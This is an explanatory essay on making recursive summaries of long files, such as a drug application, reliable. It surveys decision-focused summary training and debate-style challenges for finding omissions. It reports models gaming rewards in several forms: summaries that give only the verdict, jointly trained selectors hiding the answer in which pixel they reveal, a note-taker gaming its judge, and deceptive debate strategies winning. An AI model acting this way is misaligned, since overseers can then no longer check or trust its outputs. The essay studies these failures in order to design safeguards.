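An address can also lead to the wrong text if the source has changed. Suppose the company replaces its liver report after the leaves have finished. The address still works, but the root may combine new results with a summary of the old ones. The system in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) guards against this by checking the identity, version and contents of the stored item before using it. If the checks are inconclusive, the system keeps the exact text in view instead of relying on the address.

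### What no summary hints at

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that gists can be very short "without risking information loss", because the system keeps every original and the model can fetch it when a gist is insufficient. The weakness is that the model may misjudge whether a gist is sufficient. If a leaf omits the memo explaining that the trial tested a capsule and not the tablet the company wants to sell, the summary may still look complete. The root then has no reason to check the originals, even though a single lookup would retrieve the memo.

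Colaco and Lahjouji argue that being able to recover discarded material usually matters more than any method of scoring what to keep. That seems right when a later question points to the missing material, as a report of contamination points to the batch numbers. In the memo example, the root needs some other prompt to go back to the source. An opponent with access to the source could provide one, but other remedies take less effort.

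One way back to the source is an index of everything the leaves omitted. If the drug file has 500 items and each entry takes 15 tokens, the index adds at most 7,500 tokens, less than the 10,000 tokens of question-blind summaries assumed earlier. The entries have to describe content. "Company memo, two pages" gives the root little basis for retrieving the memo, whereas "memo on capsule and tablet versions" would show its relevance to a root that has the application for a tablet.

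*Clarify, Then Focus* (Arbuzov, Dave and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable index for customer-service calls. A model rewrites each call as short statements, each with its location in the transcript and tags for its topic, its purpose and whether it describes a fact or an intention. A program can then pull out, for example, every offer of a phone line. On 66 calls, selecting statements by topic helped several weaker models decide whether the company should stop making an offer, but it made others worse. This index covers statements the system kept, so it doesn't show how well an index of omissions would work. A narrow search can also mislead. In one example from the paper, a customer refuses a phone line until after a move, then agrees to get one later, and a search for refusals alone would miss the agreement.

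Another remedy is to give the root a random sample of original passages. This doesn't depend on any leaf's judgment, but it will probably miss any single item. A sample of 25 items from 500 has a 5% chance of including the memo. It has about a 65% chance of including at least one of 20 headache reports that the leaves dropped as minor, and finding one would give the root a reason to search for the rest.

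A leaf can also reserve part of its summary for rare or anomalous items, such as 100 tokens out of 500. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) applies a strict version of this to agents. Its system never removes anything the user wrote, and it reports a problem if the conversation still doesn't fit. Dates may deserve reserved space too. In *The Sleeping Agent*, Kyrkewood (2026) found that summarizing old conversation worked much better than cutting it off for factual questions, but questions about time remained much harder than with the full conversation. In a drug file, a liver injury may not count against the drug if it began before the first dose.

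| Remedy | The memo about capsules | Twenty headache reports dropped as minor | Cost for the drug file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of omissions | Found if the entry describes the content and the root sees why it matters | Visible as many similar entries | Up to about 7,500 tokens |
| Random sample of 25 items | 5% chance of inclusion | 65% chance of including at least one | About 10,000 tokens |
| Reserved fifth of each summary | Found if the leaf recognises it as unusual | Probably missed, since each looks ordinary | A fifth less room for everything else |

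For a file of this size, I would start with the index, because it gives the root at least a chance of noticing any omitted item. Its main limitation is scale, since an index of 50,000 items would be 750,000 tokens long and would need summarizing too. A keyword search of the source still works at that size. The root could search for each important term in the application, including "tablet", whether or not any summary suggests a problem.

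## Choosing and training summaries by the decisions they support

A developer can also test many summaries on a reader and keep the ones that lead to the right decision. This applies the criterion directly, because the reader's decision determines the score. But a summarizer can get a high score by telling the reader what to decide and leaving out the reasons.

### Choosing sentences that preserve a prediction

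*Decision-Focused Summarization* (Hsu and Tan, 2021) describes an early method of this kind, DecSum. Hsu and Tan point out that a question alone can be a poor guide to relevance. If the question is about a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer, a summary of the patient's notes might include every sentence that mentions the pancreas. A model trained on past cases may have learned that smoking is related to the disease, so a summary that preserves the model's prediction would also keep the patient's smoking history.

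Hsu and Tan tested DecSum on Yelp restaurant reviews. The task was to use the text of a restaurant's first ten reviews to predict its average rating after 50. They trained a language model called Longformer to make this prediction, then had DecSum pick a few sentences from the ten reviews as the summary.

If X is the full text, M the summary and f the rating that the model predicts from a text, DecSum tries to minimize the sum of three losses:

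- faithfulness: log |f(M) − f(X)|
- representativeness: log W(M, X)
- redundancy: the sum, over the sentences in M, of each one's similarity to the most similar other sentence in M

The first loss is low when the summary and the full text lead to nearly the same prediction. For the second, the model predicts a rating from each sentence separately. W, the Wasserstein distance, is how far the summary's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the spread of ratings in the full text. If the text has four sentences rated 2, 3, 4 and 5, a summary made of the sentences rated 4 and 5 has a distance of 1, and one made of those rated 3 and 4 has a distance of 0.5. The third loss discourages repetition. Each loss can have its own weight, but the main version weights them equally.

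The second loss matters when evidence points both ways. Suppose a drug file reports liver injuries and normal heart tests, which together give an 8.6% chance of harm. A summary that mentions only a slight excess of headaches gives a similar figure, 7.3%, but leaves out the liver injuries, a serious warning that the heart tests offset. The liver injuries alone would give 29.6% and the heart tests alone 1.2%, so a summary that omits either finding would represent the file badly.

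DecSum builds the summary one sentence at a time, adding at each step the remaining sentence that gives the lowest total loss. The first step uses only representativeness, because otherwise the method could get stuck on the single sentence that best matches the overall prediction. DecSum also keeps the four best partial summaries at each step to avoid committing to one too early.

The table shows mean squared errors, in stars, for summaries of about 50 tokens.

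| What the model read | Error against its full-text prediction | Error against the later rating |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reviews | 0 | 0.135 |
| DecSum | 0.0005 | 0.136 |
| DecSum without representativeness | 0.0002 | 0.135 |
| Two conventional summarizers | 0.339 and 0.368 | 0.478 and 0.502 |
| Random sentences | 0.356 | 0.475 |
| Sentences the model relied on most, by two measures | 0.436 and 0.539 | 0.565 and 0.715 |

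An error of 0.0005 corresponds to about 0.02 stars, compared with 0.58 stars or more for the other methods. But DecSum was tested with the same model it used to choose sentences, and a search over enough combinations can match almost any prediction. If ten reviews contain 100 sentences and a summary has room for three, there are 161,700 possible summaries. If their predictions were spread evenly between one and five stars, about 1,600 of them would be within 0.02 stars of the target, regardless of their content.

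A test with people avoids this problem. Hsu and Tan showed online workers summaries of two restaurants in the same city whose average ratings were the same over their first ten reviews but differed by at least one star after 50. The workers were asked which restaurant would have the higher rating after 50 reviews. With DecSum, they chose correctly 54.7% of the time, significantly better than guessing. They scored 50.7% with random sentences, 49.7% with a conventional summarizer and 48.8% with sentences chosen for their influence on the model.

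With three guesses for each of 200 pairs, the four-point lead over random sentences could be due to chance. The model did far better than people on the same pairs, choosing correctly 85.5% of the time from DecSum's summaries. Part of this gap may reflect how hard the task is for people. Hsu and Tan didn't measure how well people would do with all ten reviews, because participants in early trials found that much text overwhelming.

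### Rewarding summaries for right answers

DecSum searches for a new set of sentences each time it summarizes. A developer can avoid this search by training a summarizer to write summaries that lead to right answers. Cui, Weng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Less Is More* with a system called CORE. Its summarizer has 1.5 billion parameters, and its reader, which answers from the summary, has 14 billion.

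In the first of two training stages, the summarizer learns to imitate summaries written by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, using only those that improved the reader's answers. If the reader was right without a summary and wrong with one, the summarizer learns to write nothing.

In the second stage, the summarizer writes five summaries of the same documents for each question. The reader answers from each one, and the summary's reward depends on how well the answer matches the known correct answer:

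reward = exact match + α × F1

Exact match is 1 or 0, and α sets how much F1's partial credit counts. Training then makes the summaries with above-average rewards more likely. If α is 0.5, and two summaries lead to the right answer while three lead to answers with no overlap with it, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 and 0. After subtracting the average of 0.6 and dividing by the standard deviation, the two good summaries score about 1.2 and the others about −0.8.

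If all five summaries get the same reward, the summarizer learns nothing from that question. This could easily happen with a drug file that contains two strong signals of harm. Any summary that included either signal would lead to rejection, so keeping both would bring no extra reward.

The table compares the percentage of exact matches when the reader had five full documents, averaging over 700 tokens in total, and when it had a summary of 32 to 58 tokens.

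| Set of questions | Full documents | Summarizer after the first stage | Summarizer after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.0 | 34.2 | 41.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 60.3 | 65.6 |
| HotpotQA | 33.0 | 29.0 | 33.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.6 | 30.3 | 36.7 |

Training by reward added about five to seven points. The comparison with full documents is less fair, because the summarizer had been trained on the same kind of question and the reader had not. When Cui and colleagues trained the summarizer on Natural Questions and tested it on HotpotQA, it scored 32.2, slightly below the score with full documents.

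TaC-C, a later system described in *Thinking as Compression* (2026), uses the same kind of reward. One model reasons in writing about a question and a long text, and a second model answers from that reasoning alone. The reward depends on the answer's accuracy and on whether the reasoning keeps to a length limit. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average F1 on four sets of questions was 70.1 when the reasoning was limited to a quarter of the text's length and 70.0 at an eighth, compared with 55.6 for the full text. With Qwen3-8B, it was 65.1 at a quarter and 52.9 for the full text. On Natural Questions, though, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 60.4 with the full text to 52.5.

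The largest improvement for Llama was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where F1 rose from 54.0 to 77.7. These questions require linking several facts, so the first model may have improved the score by working out the answer, leaving the second model little to do but repeat it.

### A summary that contains only the verdict

A regulator can't check a summary of a drug file that says only "reject". Yet if the summarizer judged the file correctly, the summary is hard to improve on by this criterion, because it is one word long and leads the regulator to the right verdict with zero decision loss.

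For example, a summarizer might count the same patients' headaches twice and wrongly write "reject". A regulator could notice the overlap from both headache reports and the patients' names, but not from the word "reject" alone.

The loss from such mistakes can be estimated using the earlier strong signal. The drug is worth 76.5 on average to a regulator who always learns whether that signal is present. If a summarizer passes on only a verdict and gets it wrong for 5% of files, the regulator loses about 5 per drug. If the summary included the evidence and the regulator caught four in five of these mistakes, the loss would be about 1.

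CORE's training reward doesn't distinguish between a summary that supplies evidence and one that supplies the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the United States stopped drafting for the Vietnam War. CORE's summary gives the year as 1973, and the reader answers correctly. The summary also says that the draft system "was later updated to include draft priority numbers", although the source describes a drawing for these numbers in February 1972. This mistake didn't affect the answer, so the reward wouldn't have discouraged it.

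TaC-C is meant to prevent this by giving no reward when the reasoning discloses the answer directly. However, the rule is difficult to apply when the answer is itself the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when Gina launched an advertising campaign, and the model's reasoning could hardly be useful without giving the date, 29 January 2023, as it does. For a drug approval, a rule could ban the words "approve" and "reject", but a summarizer could still reveal the decision by writing "the liver risk is unacceptable".

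*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a test that doesn't depend on particular words. Its system rewrites questions to help a model reason about them, and is penalized if a rewrite suddenly makes the answer much easier for a separate model to predict. Applied to summaries, this test would also penalize good evidence, since a report of liver injuries should make rejection easier to predict. It would be better to delete any stated conclusions from the summary and check whether a reader still reaches the same verdict from the remaining findings.

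### Encoding a verdict in the choice of sentences

Banning conclusions doesn't solve the problem if the summarizer can choose which facts to quote. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found an extreme case in methods for explaining image classifiers (*Have We Learned to Explain?*, 2021). One model, the selector, receives the whole image and picks the parts that are supposed to matter. A second model, the predictor, receives only those parts and identifies the image. The two train together, with a reward for correct predictions and, in most of these methods, a penalty for selecting too much.

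With a method called L2X, the selector revealed a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly. A single pixel is almost no evidence of which digit someone wrote. The selector had identified the digit and used the pixel's position as a code, which the predictor had learned. Each image in this collection has 784 pixels, so the choice of pixel can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

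Jethani and colleagues prove that this result is expected when the image determines the answer and the number of pixels is at least the number of possible answers. If training also penalizes each extra pixel, the pair does best by revealing at most one pixel.

A summarizer could do the same with accurate quotations. If it were trained together with its reader, it might quote the first sentence of a chunk to mean "approve" and the last to mean "reject". The reader would reach the right verdict, but the regulator would learn nothing about the drug.

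To detect such codes, the researchers trained a separate evaluator on images with about half the pixels hidden at random. It had never trained on the selector's choices, so it couldn't have learned the code. It identified only 11.4% of the digits from L2X's single pixels, about as many as it would have by guessing. Training a new predictor on L2X's own selections wouldn't have exposed the problem, because that predictor could have learned the code too.

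They also used random selections to train the predictor in a new method, REAL-X. The original predictor then identified 93.8% of the digits, slightly fewer than with L2X, but the independent evaluator identified 86.7%. In a test on chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods' selections by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X had 3.57.

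Training the two models together also hid facts that determine which other facts matter. In tests with artificial data, one number determined which of two formulas produced the answer. The jointly trained methods selected that number in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did. Suppose a drug file contains a note that one hospital's laboratory machine was faulty. A summarizer might correctly quote only the other hospitals' results but leave out the note. The regulator then could not tell that one hospital's results were missing, or why.

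DecSum and CORE keep the reader fixed while choosing or training summaries, so the reader can't learn an arbitrary code. But the choice of facts can convey a verdict. In the file with liver injuries and clear heart tests, the chance of harm is 8.6% and the regulator should approve the drug. A summarizer that had misjudged the file could quote the liver injuries accurately and omit the heart tests, which would raise the regulator's estimate to 29.6% and lead to rejection.

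### Dependence on the reader used in training

A summary that works for one reader may not work for another. In the restaurant experiment, the same summaries led the model to the right choice 85.5% of the time, but led people to it only 54.7% of the time.

Summaries seem to transfer better between models. When Cui and colleagues gave CORE's summaries to Llama-3.1-8B, which wasn't used in training, it scored 0.7 to 6.6 points higher than with the full documents. This doesn't show that the summaries contained good evidence, however, because a summary that states the answer will work for almost any model.

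*EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to select sentences for one model, Gemma-2-9B, and tested it with two others on 500 HotpotQA questions. The selected sentences raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 28.0% with the full documents to 45.0%, but GPT-4o mini's fell from 35.8% to 35.0%. Claude did unusually badly with the full documents, and every other compressor in the test also raised Claude's score, so most of the gain probably wasn't specific to this system.

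Training can also exploit weaknesses in the model that provides the reward. *MEMENTO* (2026) trained a system to take notes on long texts, using a language model to judge its final answers. In early experiments, the system often gamed the judge. The paper therefore screened answers for signs of this, such as hedging and excessive length, and used a different judge for the final evaluation. The second judge was a larger model from the same family, so it may share some of the first one's weaknesses.

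Rewarding a summary for leading a model to the same decision as the full text also preserves the model's mistakes. DecSum's model picked the wrong restaurant in 24% of pairs even when it had all ten reviews of each, and summaries that always led it to the same choice would preserve all of those errors. Similarly, if the model misses liver injuries in a long drug file, a summary that mentions them gets a low score for changing the verdict, so the summarizer would be trained to leave them out.

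CORE avoids this by rewarding answers that match the truth. When the truth is unknown, developers may have to rely on the reader's behaviour. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a summarizer whose reward comes entirely from how a fixed model continues its work. This allows training without known answers, but the reward can't measure whether the model was right.

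### What each safeguard prevents

Several safeguards can make training by decisions safer, but each addresses only part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several readers | Wording that works on only one model | Every reader understands "reject". |
| Varied losses | A verdict without the chance of harm | The summary gives a number with no evidence. |
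| Hidden follow-up questions | A summary with no evidence | Nobody asks about the missing fact. |
| Verbatim evidence with sources | Invented or altered findings | The quotations show only one side. |
| Reward for accuracy against the truth | Copying the reader's mistakes | The summary gives only a correct verdict. |

There should be several readers, as different from each other as possible, and at least one should take no part in training. If a person will make the decision, some of the readers should be people.

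Varying the losses means scoring the same summary for regulators with different priorities. If the loss from approving a harmful drug is 300, the regulator should reject above a 25% chance of harm. If the loss is 900, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 1,500, the threshold is 6.25%. At a 10.6% chance of harm, the first regulator should approve the drug and the other two should reject it, so no single verdict is right for all three. A summary that gives only the 10.6% chance of harm lets each regulator make the right decision, even though it includes none of the evidence behind that figure.

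After the summarizer has finished, the tester could ask follow-up questions that require that evidence, such as which organ was affected, how many patients had injuries or whether any result suggested the opposite. The summarizer must not see these questions in advance, or it could keep only the answers.

The closest published method appears to be *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summarizer for agents' past conversations. It hides parts of the original conversation and rewards the summarizer when its summary helps a fixed model reconstruct them. This discourages summaries that give only a verdict, but it rewards recovering text regardless of whether that text matters to a decision. In a drug file, the investigators' names could count as much as the liver injuries. It would be better to test summaries with questions from people who review drug applications, though longer lists of questions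 require longer summaries.

Verbatim quotations let a reader check each finding against the source. Tungsununtham and colleagues chose to select whole sentences partly because systems that write their own summaries can invent details or answer the question themselves. In their reward, τ is the share of the text kept and α is the weight on accuracy:

- right answer: α + (1 − α)(1 − τ)
- wrong answer: −(1 − α)(1 − τ)

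If α is 0.8, a right answer from 5% of the text scores 0.99, and one from 50% scores 0.90. A wrong answer scores −0.19 with 5% of the text and −0.10 with 50%. The system therefore learns to shorten the text when the reader answers correctly and to keep more of it when the reader answers incorrectly.

The researchers also removed training questions that the reader could answer without any documents, since these would have taught the system to discard everything. On HotpotQA, the final system kept 91% of the sentences that annotators marked as necessary. A version trained only to find sentences containing the answer kept 76%, so training on the reader's answers helped the final system keep sentences that link facts.

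Quotations can still mislead if the system selecting them leaves out important evidence. *ECoRAG* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also selects sentences. It labels a sentence as strong evidence if the reader can answer correctly with it but not without it, then uses these labels to train a system that adds the most promising sentences one by one until a separate model classifies the evidence as sufficient. For a drug file with liver injuries and clear heart tests, such a system might stop after the liver injuries and leave out the heart tests. Because the labels come from testing each sentence alone, the system could also miss two weak signals that matter only together. An opponent looking for counter-evidence could expose such omissions, which can't be detected from the quotations alone.

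Rewarding accuracy against the truth is the only one of these safeguards that can correct a mistake shared by every reader. It works well for questions with known answers, but the reward is noisy for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a drug has an 8% chance of harm, and approving it gains 100 if it is safe and loses 900 if it is harmful. Approval is the right decision because it gains 20 on average, but it would take outcomes from roughly 740 similar drugs to show this reliably. A developer could reduce the noise by training on artificial files with known signals and scoring each verdict by its expected value. Those files would need to resemble real ones closely, or the summarizer might learn to find planted signals and miss genuine ones.

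## Using an opponent to find what was left out

An opponent who wants to change the verdict and can search the drug file has a reason to look for evidence the summary left out, such as normal heart test results that offset the liver injuries. The opponent can then quote that evidence.

Finding such an omission takes far more computation than checking one. By the earlier estimate, testing 500 items by adding each one to a 1,000-token summary takes about 10 million tokens. If an opponent names one item, the judge only has to read the summary 20 times with it and 20 times without it, which takes about 40,000 tokens. The gap is wider for pairs of items that change the verdict only when both are added. Testing all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 billion tokens, while checking one named pair still takes about 40,000.

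The opponent still has to search the source, but unlike the leaves, it starts with the finished summary and the verdict, so it can look specifically for passages that would change the verdict.

An opponent can also reduce how much information a judge needs to compare two lists, for example to find out whether any patient on a blood thinner had internal bleeding. An opponent who finds such a patient only has to give the patient's number, and the judge can check that patient's entry in each list without receiving either list in full. If the opponent names nobody, the judge can't tell whether no such patient exists or the opponent missed one.

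### From debate to summaries

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this kind of contest as a way for people to supervise models on tasks too hard to judge directly. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each model tries to win, and exposing the other's mistakes helps it do so. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the researchers acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

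They also considered sources too large for the judge to read, and suggested letting the models show the judge small parts. This works only if those parts are genuine, so in a pipeline a program should fetch every quotation from the stored file.

A judge can settle a dispute about a very large total with one small check. Suppose Alice misstates how many of the first 1,048,576 whole numbers are prime. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. At least one of them is therefore wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one number to check.

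In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs compete to convince an image classifier that received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge needs to read. One side writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads which step it is, then checks its result against its two inputs. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits in total. The proof assumes that the honest side plays perfectly and that every step has a definite right result.

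A tree of summaries is structured similarly, because each summary depends on the texts beneath it. But there is no exact rule for what a summary must contain, and the verdict can be wrong even if every summary is defensible. For example, ten leaves could each reasonably drop one weak signal. The judge therefore has to test the verdict as well as the disputed summary.

### The challenge procedure

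For a tree of summaries, the contest could work as follows:

1. The defender submits the final summary and the verdict it supports.
2. The objector quotes an omitted item or set of items, with locations, and states the verdict they would lead to.
3. A program fetches the passages from the source. If the quotations don't match, the challenge fails.
4. The judge gives a verdict from the summary with and without the passages, several times each. If the verdict doesn't reliably change, the challenge fails.
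5. The defender accepts the omission or disputes it, quoting a passage or a lower summary in reply.
6. If the defender disputes it, the judge goes down one layer on that branch and reads the text there. This repeats until the judge can settle the point or reaches the original page.
7. If the challenge succeeds, the pipeline adds the item to the summary, and the objector may challenge the new version.

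Suppose the final summary of the drug file mentions only a slight excess of headaches. Based on that summary, the estimated chance of harm is 7.3%, so the judge approves the drug. The objector then quotes a passage from chunk 14 that describes a pattern of liver injuries in twelve patients. With that passage added, the estimate rises to 38.7% and the judge rejects the drug.

The defender replies that another medicine caused the injuries and quotes the middle-layer summary for chunks 11 to 15, which attributes them to "a second medicine known to damage the liver". The judge goes down to the leaf summary for chunk 14 and reads that "some" of the twelve patients took that medicine. The two sides disagree about how many, so the judge opens the original page, where a table shows that three took it and nine didn't. If nine unexplained injuries still amount to the strong signal, the challenge succeeds.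 The judge has read three summaries and one page, perhaps 2,500 tokens of a 200,000-token file.

The judge has to read the quoted passages themselves, not just a description of them. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three models as judges of whether statements contained errors. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, they found 98% as many errors as they did with the whole text. However, these were errors in what a text said, and an omission may be harder to recognise.

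The closest published procedure is probably *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which looks for limitations that scientific papers don't state. One model quotes evidence for a concern, and another defends the paper with an opposing quotation. The first model then refines the concern or concedes. A moderator rules on the dispute and can split it into narrower ones. The moderator checks whether the concern is concrete, grounded in the paper and unanswered, but not whether it would change a decision.

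*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) uses a shorter exchange to review summaries of long documents. Models debate each alleged problem for one turn and choose to keep or discard it. But each model receives the original text, which the judge of a recursive summary can't read.

### Judges who have not read the text

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, often the wrong one. A summary is a little like consultancy because the reader hears from only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in a 2023 experiment with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

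*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with long passages. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when only the debaters could read the passage, and in 2024, debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of the gain may come from retrieving evidence rather than better checking. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hiding the text an artificial barrier. Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to supervise a more capable model, but they matter much less for a recursive pipeline,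 where the judge really can't read the source and the purpose is to retrieve missing evidence.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge debates about stories it never saw. The judge read at most 600 words of argument. They started with 35 debating strategies, such as using statistics or claiming authority, and repeatedly replaced the less successful half with variations on the rest. In one run, strategies that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts (correlation 0.892).

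That correlation comes from only ten questions and includes strategies the researchers deliberately kept bad, which probably inflates it. The researchers mainly compared rewarding strategies for winning with rewarding them for helping the judge find the truth, so the results don't show whether a debate is better than a summary. In the run they show in detail, deceptive strategies overtook ones based on rational argument in the last two generations.

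In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story they hadn't read and chose between two suspects. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average is about 52%, hardly better than guessing. There were only four stories, and the correct side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were harder. Debaters couldn't introduce new evidence in their rebuttals, so neither side could answer a misleading account by quoting a fact that the other had left out.

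Other recent experiments used judges who lacked expertise. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate raised people's accuracy on scientific and technical claims from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so chance may explain part of its larger gain. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy.

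Elasky and colleagues tested a setup closer to a single challenge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so long exchanges may be unnecessary. In the two combinations where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

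None of these experiments tests the challenge procedure itself, and there seems to be no published experiment in which an opponent searches a source for what a recursive summary left out and a judge checks whether each omission changes the verdict.

### Too many objections

An objector could submit every omitted item and leave the judge to find the ones that matter. This wastes time and produces false successes. If each irrelevant item has a 5% chance of appearing to change the verdict, about 25 of 500 will do so. Repeating each successful test with fresh readings reduces that number to about one.

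The simplest remedy is to limit the number of challenges. Another is to require evidence for every complaint. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and made the judge cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell by about 14%. The improvement was real but small, and nothing in the study encouraged the models to raise excessive objections.

A third remedy is to charge for failed challenges. If a successful challenge earns a reward *r* and a failed one costs *c*, it pays to challenge when the chance of success is greater than

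*c* ÷ (*c* + *r*)

A charge equal to the reward would deter anyone less than 50% sure that their challenge will succeed. That is far too strict in the drug case. Preventing the approval of a drug with a 29.6% chance of harm saves 196, so if a check costs 2, even a challenge with a 2% chance of success is worth hearing. The charge should be about 1% of the reward, which would deter challenges with less than a 1% chance of success.

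Designers of systems that check computations or contracts have proposed such charges. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), challengers may have to post a bond that they lose if the challenge fails. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) applies the same idea to users who claim that an AI agent has broken a promise. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) warns that if only one challenger can win the reward, it is difficult or impossible to keep honest challengers from losing money.

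No published study seems to have tested these charges in debates about text. They also affect only people who pay them and models whose training rewards a higher score. A limit on challenges is more likely to work for a model that is merely following instructions.

### Objections that combine several items

The objector must be able to name several omitted items at once. Suppose the summary omits both the headaches and the dizziness, which together justify rejection though neither does alone. If the objector had to challenge each omission separately, both challenges would fail.

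Allowing sets makes it possible to pad them. The judge can try removing each item in turn and leave out any that isn't needed to reach the new verdict.

A more serious problem is that an objector can choose accurate items that mislead as a group. Suppose the file covers 100 independent signs, each as informative as the headaches. A safe drug would show about 20 of them by chance. An objector who quotes ten of these can raise the apparent chance of harm to 75%. The defender should answer that the trials looked for 100 signs and found only 20, which lowers the chance to about 0.4%. If the defender miscounts, the objector can point to a particular sign. Both sides therefore need a chance to reply, even if a single critique is enough for simpler questions. Letting both sides reply also seems to be untested for summaries.

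### Facts that neither side mentions

Both sides may miss the same fact, especially if they use the same model. Language models tend to treat similar kinds of information as background, so an objector could overlook the memo about capsules and tablets for the same reason a leaf did. Both sides may also leave out a fact that helps neither of them. If one side must argue for approval and the other for rejection, neither gains by quoting evidence that the regulator should ask for another trial. The objector should therefore be free to argue for any other verdict.

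Some evidence supports letting the two sides cooperate. Jiang and colleagues asked models to find exactly where they disagreed and change their answers if persuaded. Weaker models judging difficult academic questions were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. But the researchers assume that the models are honest, and they describe an "agreement trap", in which both sides settle on the same wrong answer. In a summary, an omission would remain if the objector conceded too easily.

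Using different models as objectors might help, and a developer can measure how much by removing known decisive items from summaries and counting how often the objector finds them. This detection rate also shows how much a failed search should reassure the regulator. Suppose 10% of summaries omit something decisive. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance of an omission to about 2% if the objector finds 80% of planted omissions, but only to about 6% if it finds 40%. These figures assume that real omissions are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be too optimistic.

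### Judges who can be persuaded

A judge may also change the verdict because the objector argues well, even if the omitted item doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit the order in which information appeared. These changes moved participants' choices towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one model, so ordinary arguments may have less effect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used the tricks.

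A judge's occasional mistakes can also do lasting damage if developers train on its verdicts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that a few wrong judgments can lead to large errors in what a model learns.

The challenge procedure offers some protection, because the judge can test the quoted passage without the objector's argument and compare it with a control passage, as in the earlier tests. But some passages need explaining. For example, a report that batch 7 was contaminated may mean little to a judge who doesn't know which patients received it. The objector could supply that information by quoting a second passage.

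Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence and reasoning before they decide, but didn't test this. Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Attending to evidence may help, or better judges may just do it more often.

Adding more judges has helped people but not language models. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of groups of people with weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. No group method significantly improved the accuracy of language models, even with more judges. When similar models discussed their answers, correct minorities gave up their positions more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. For a pipeline with a model at the root, separate readings of the quoted passage are therefore safer than a discussion among several copies of that model.
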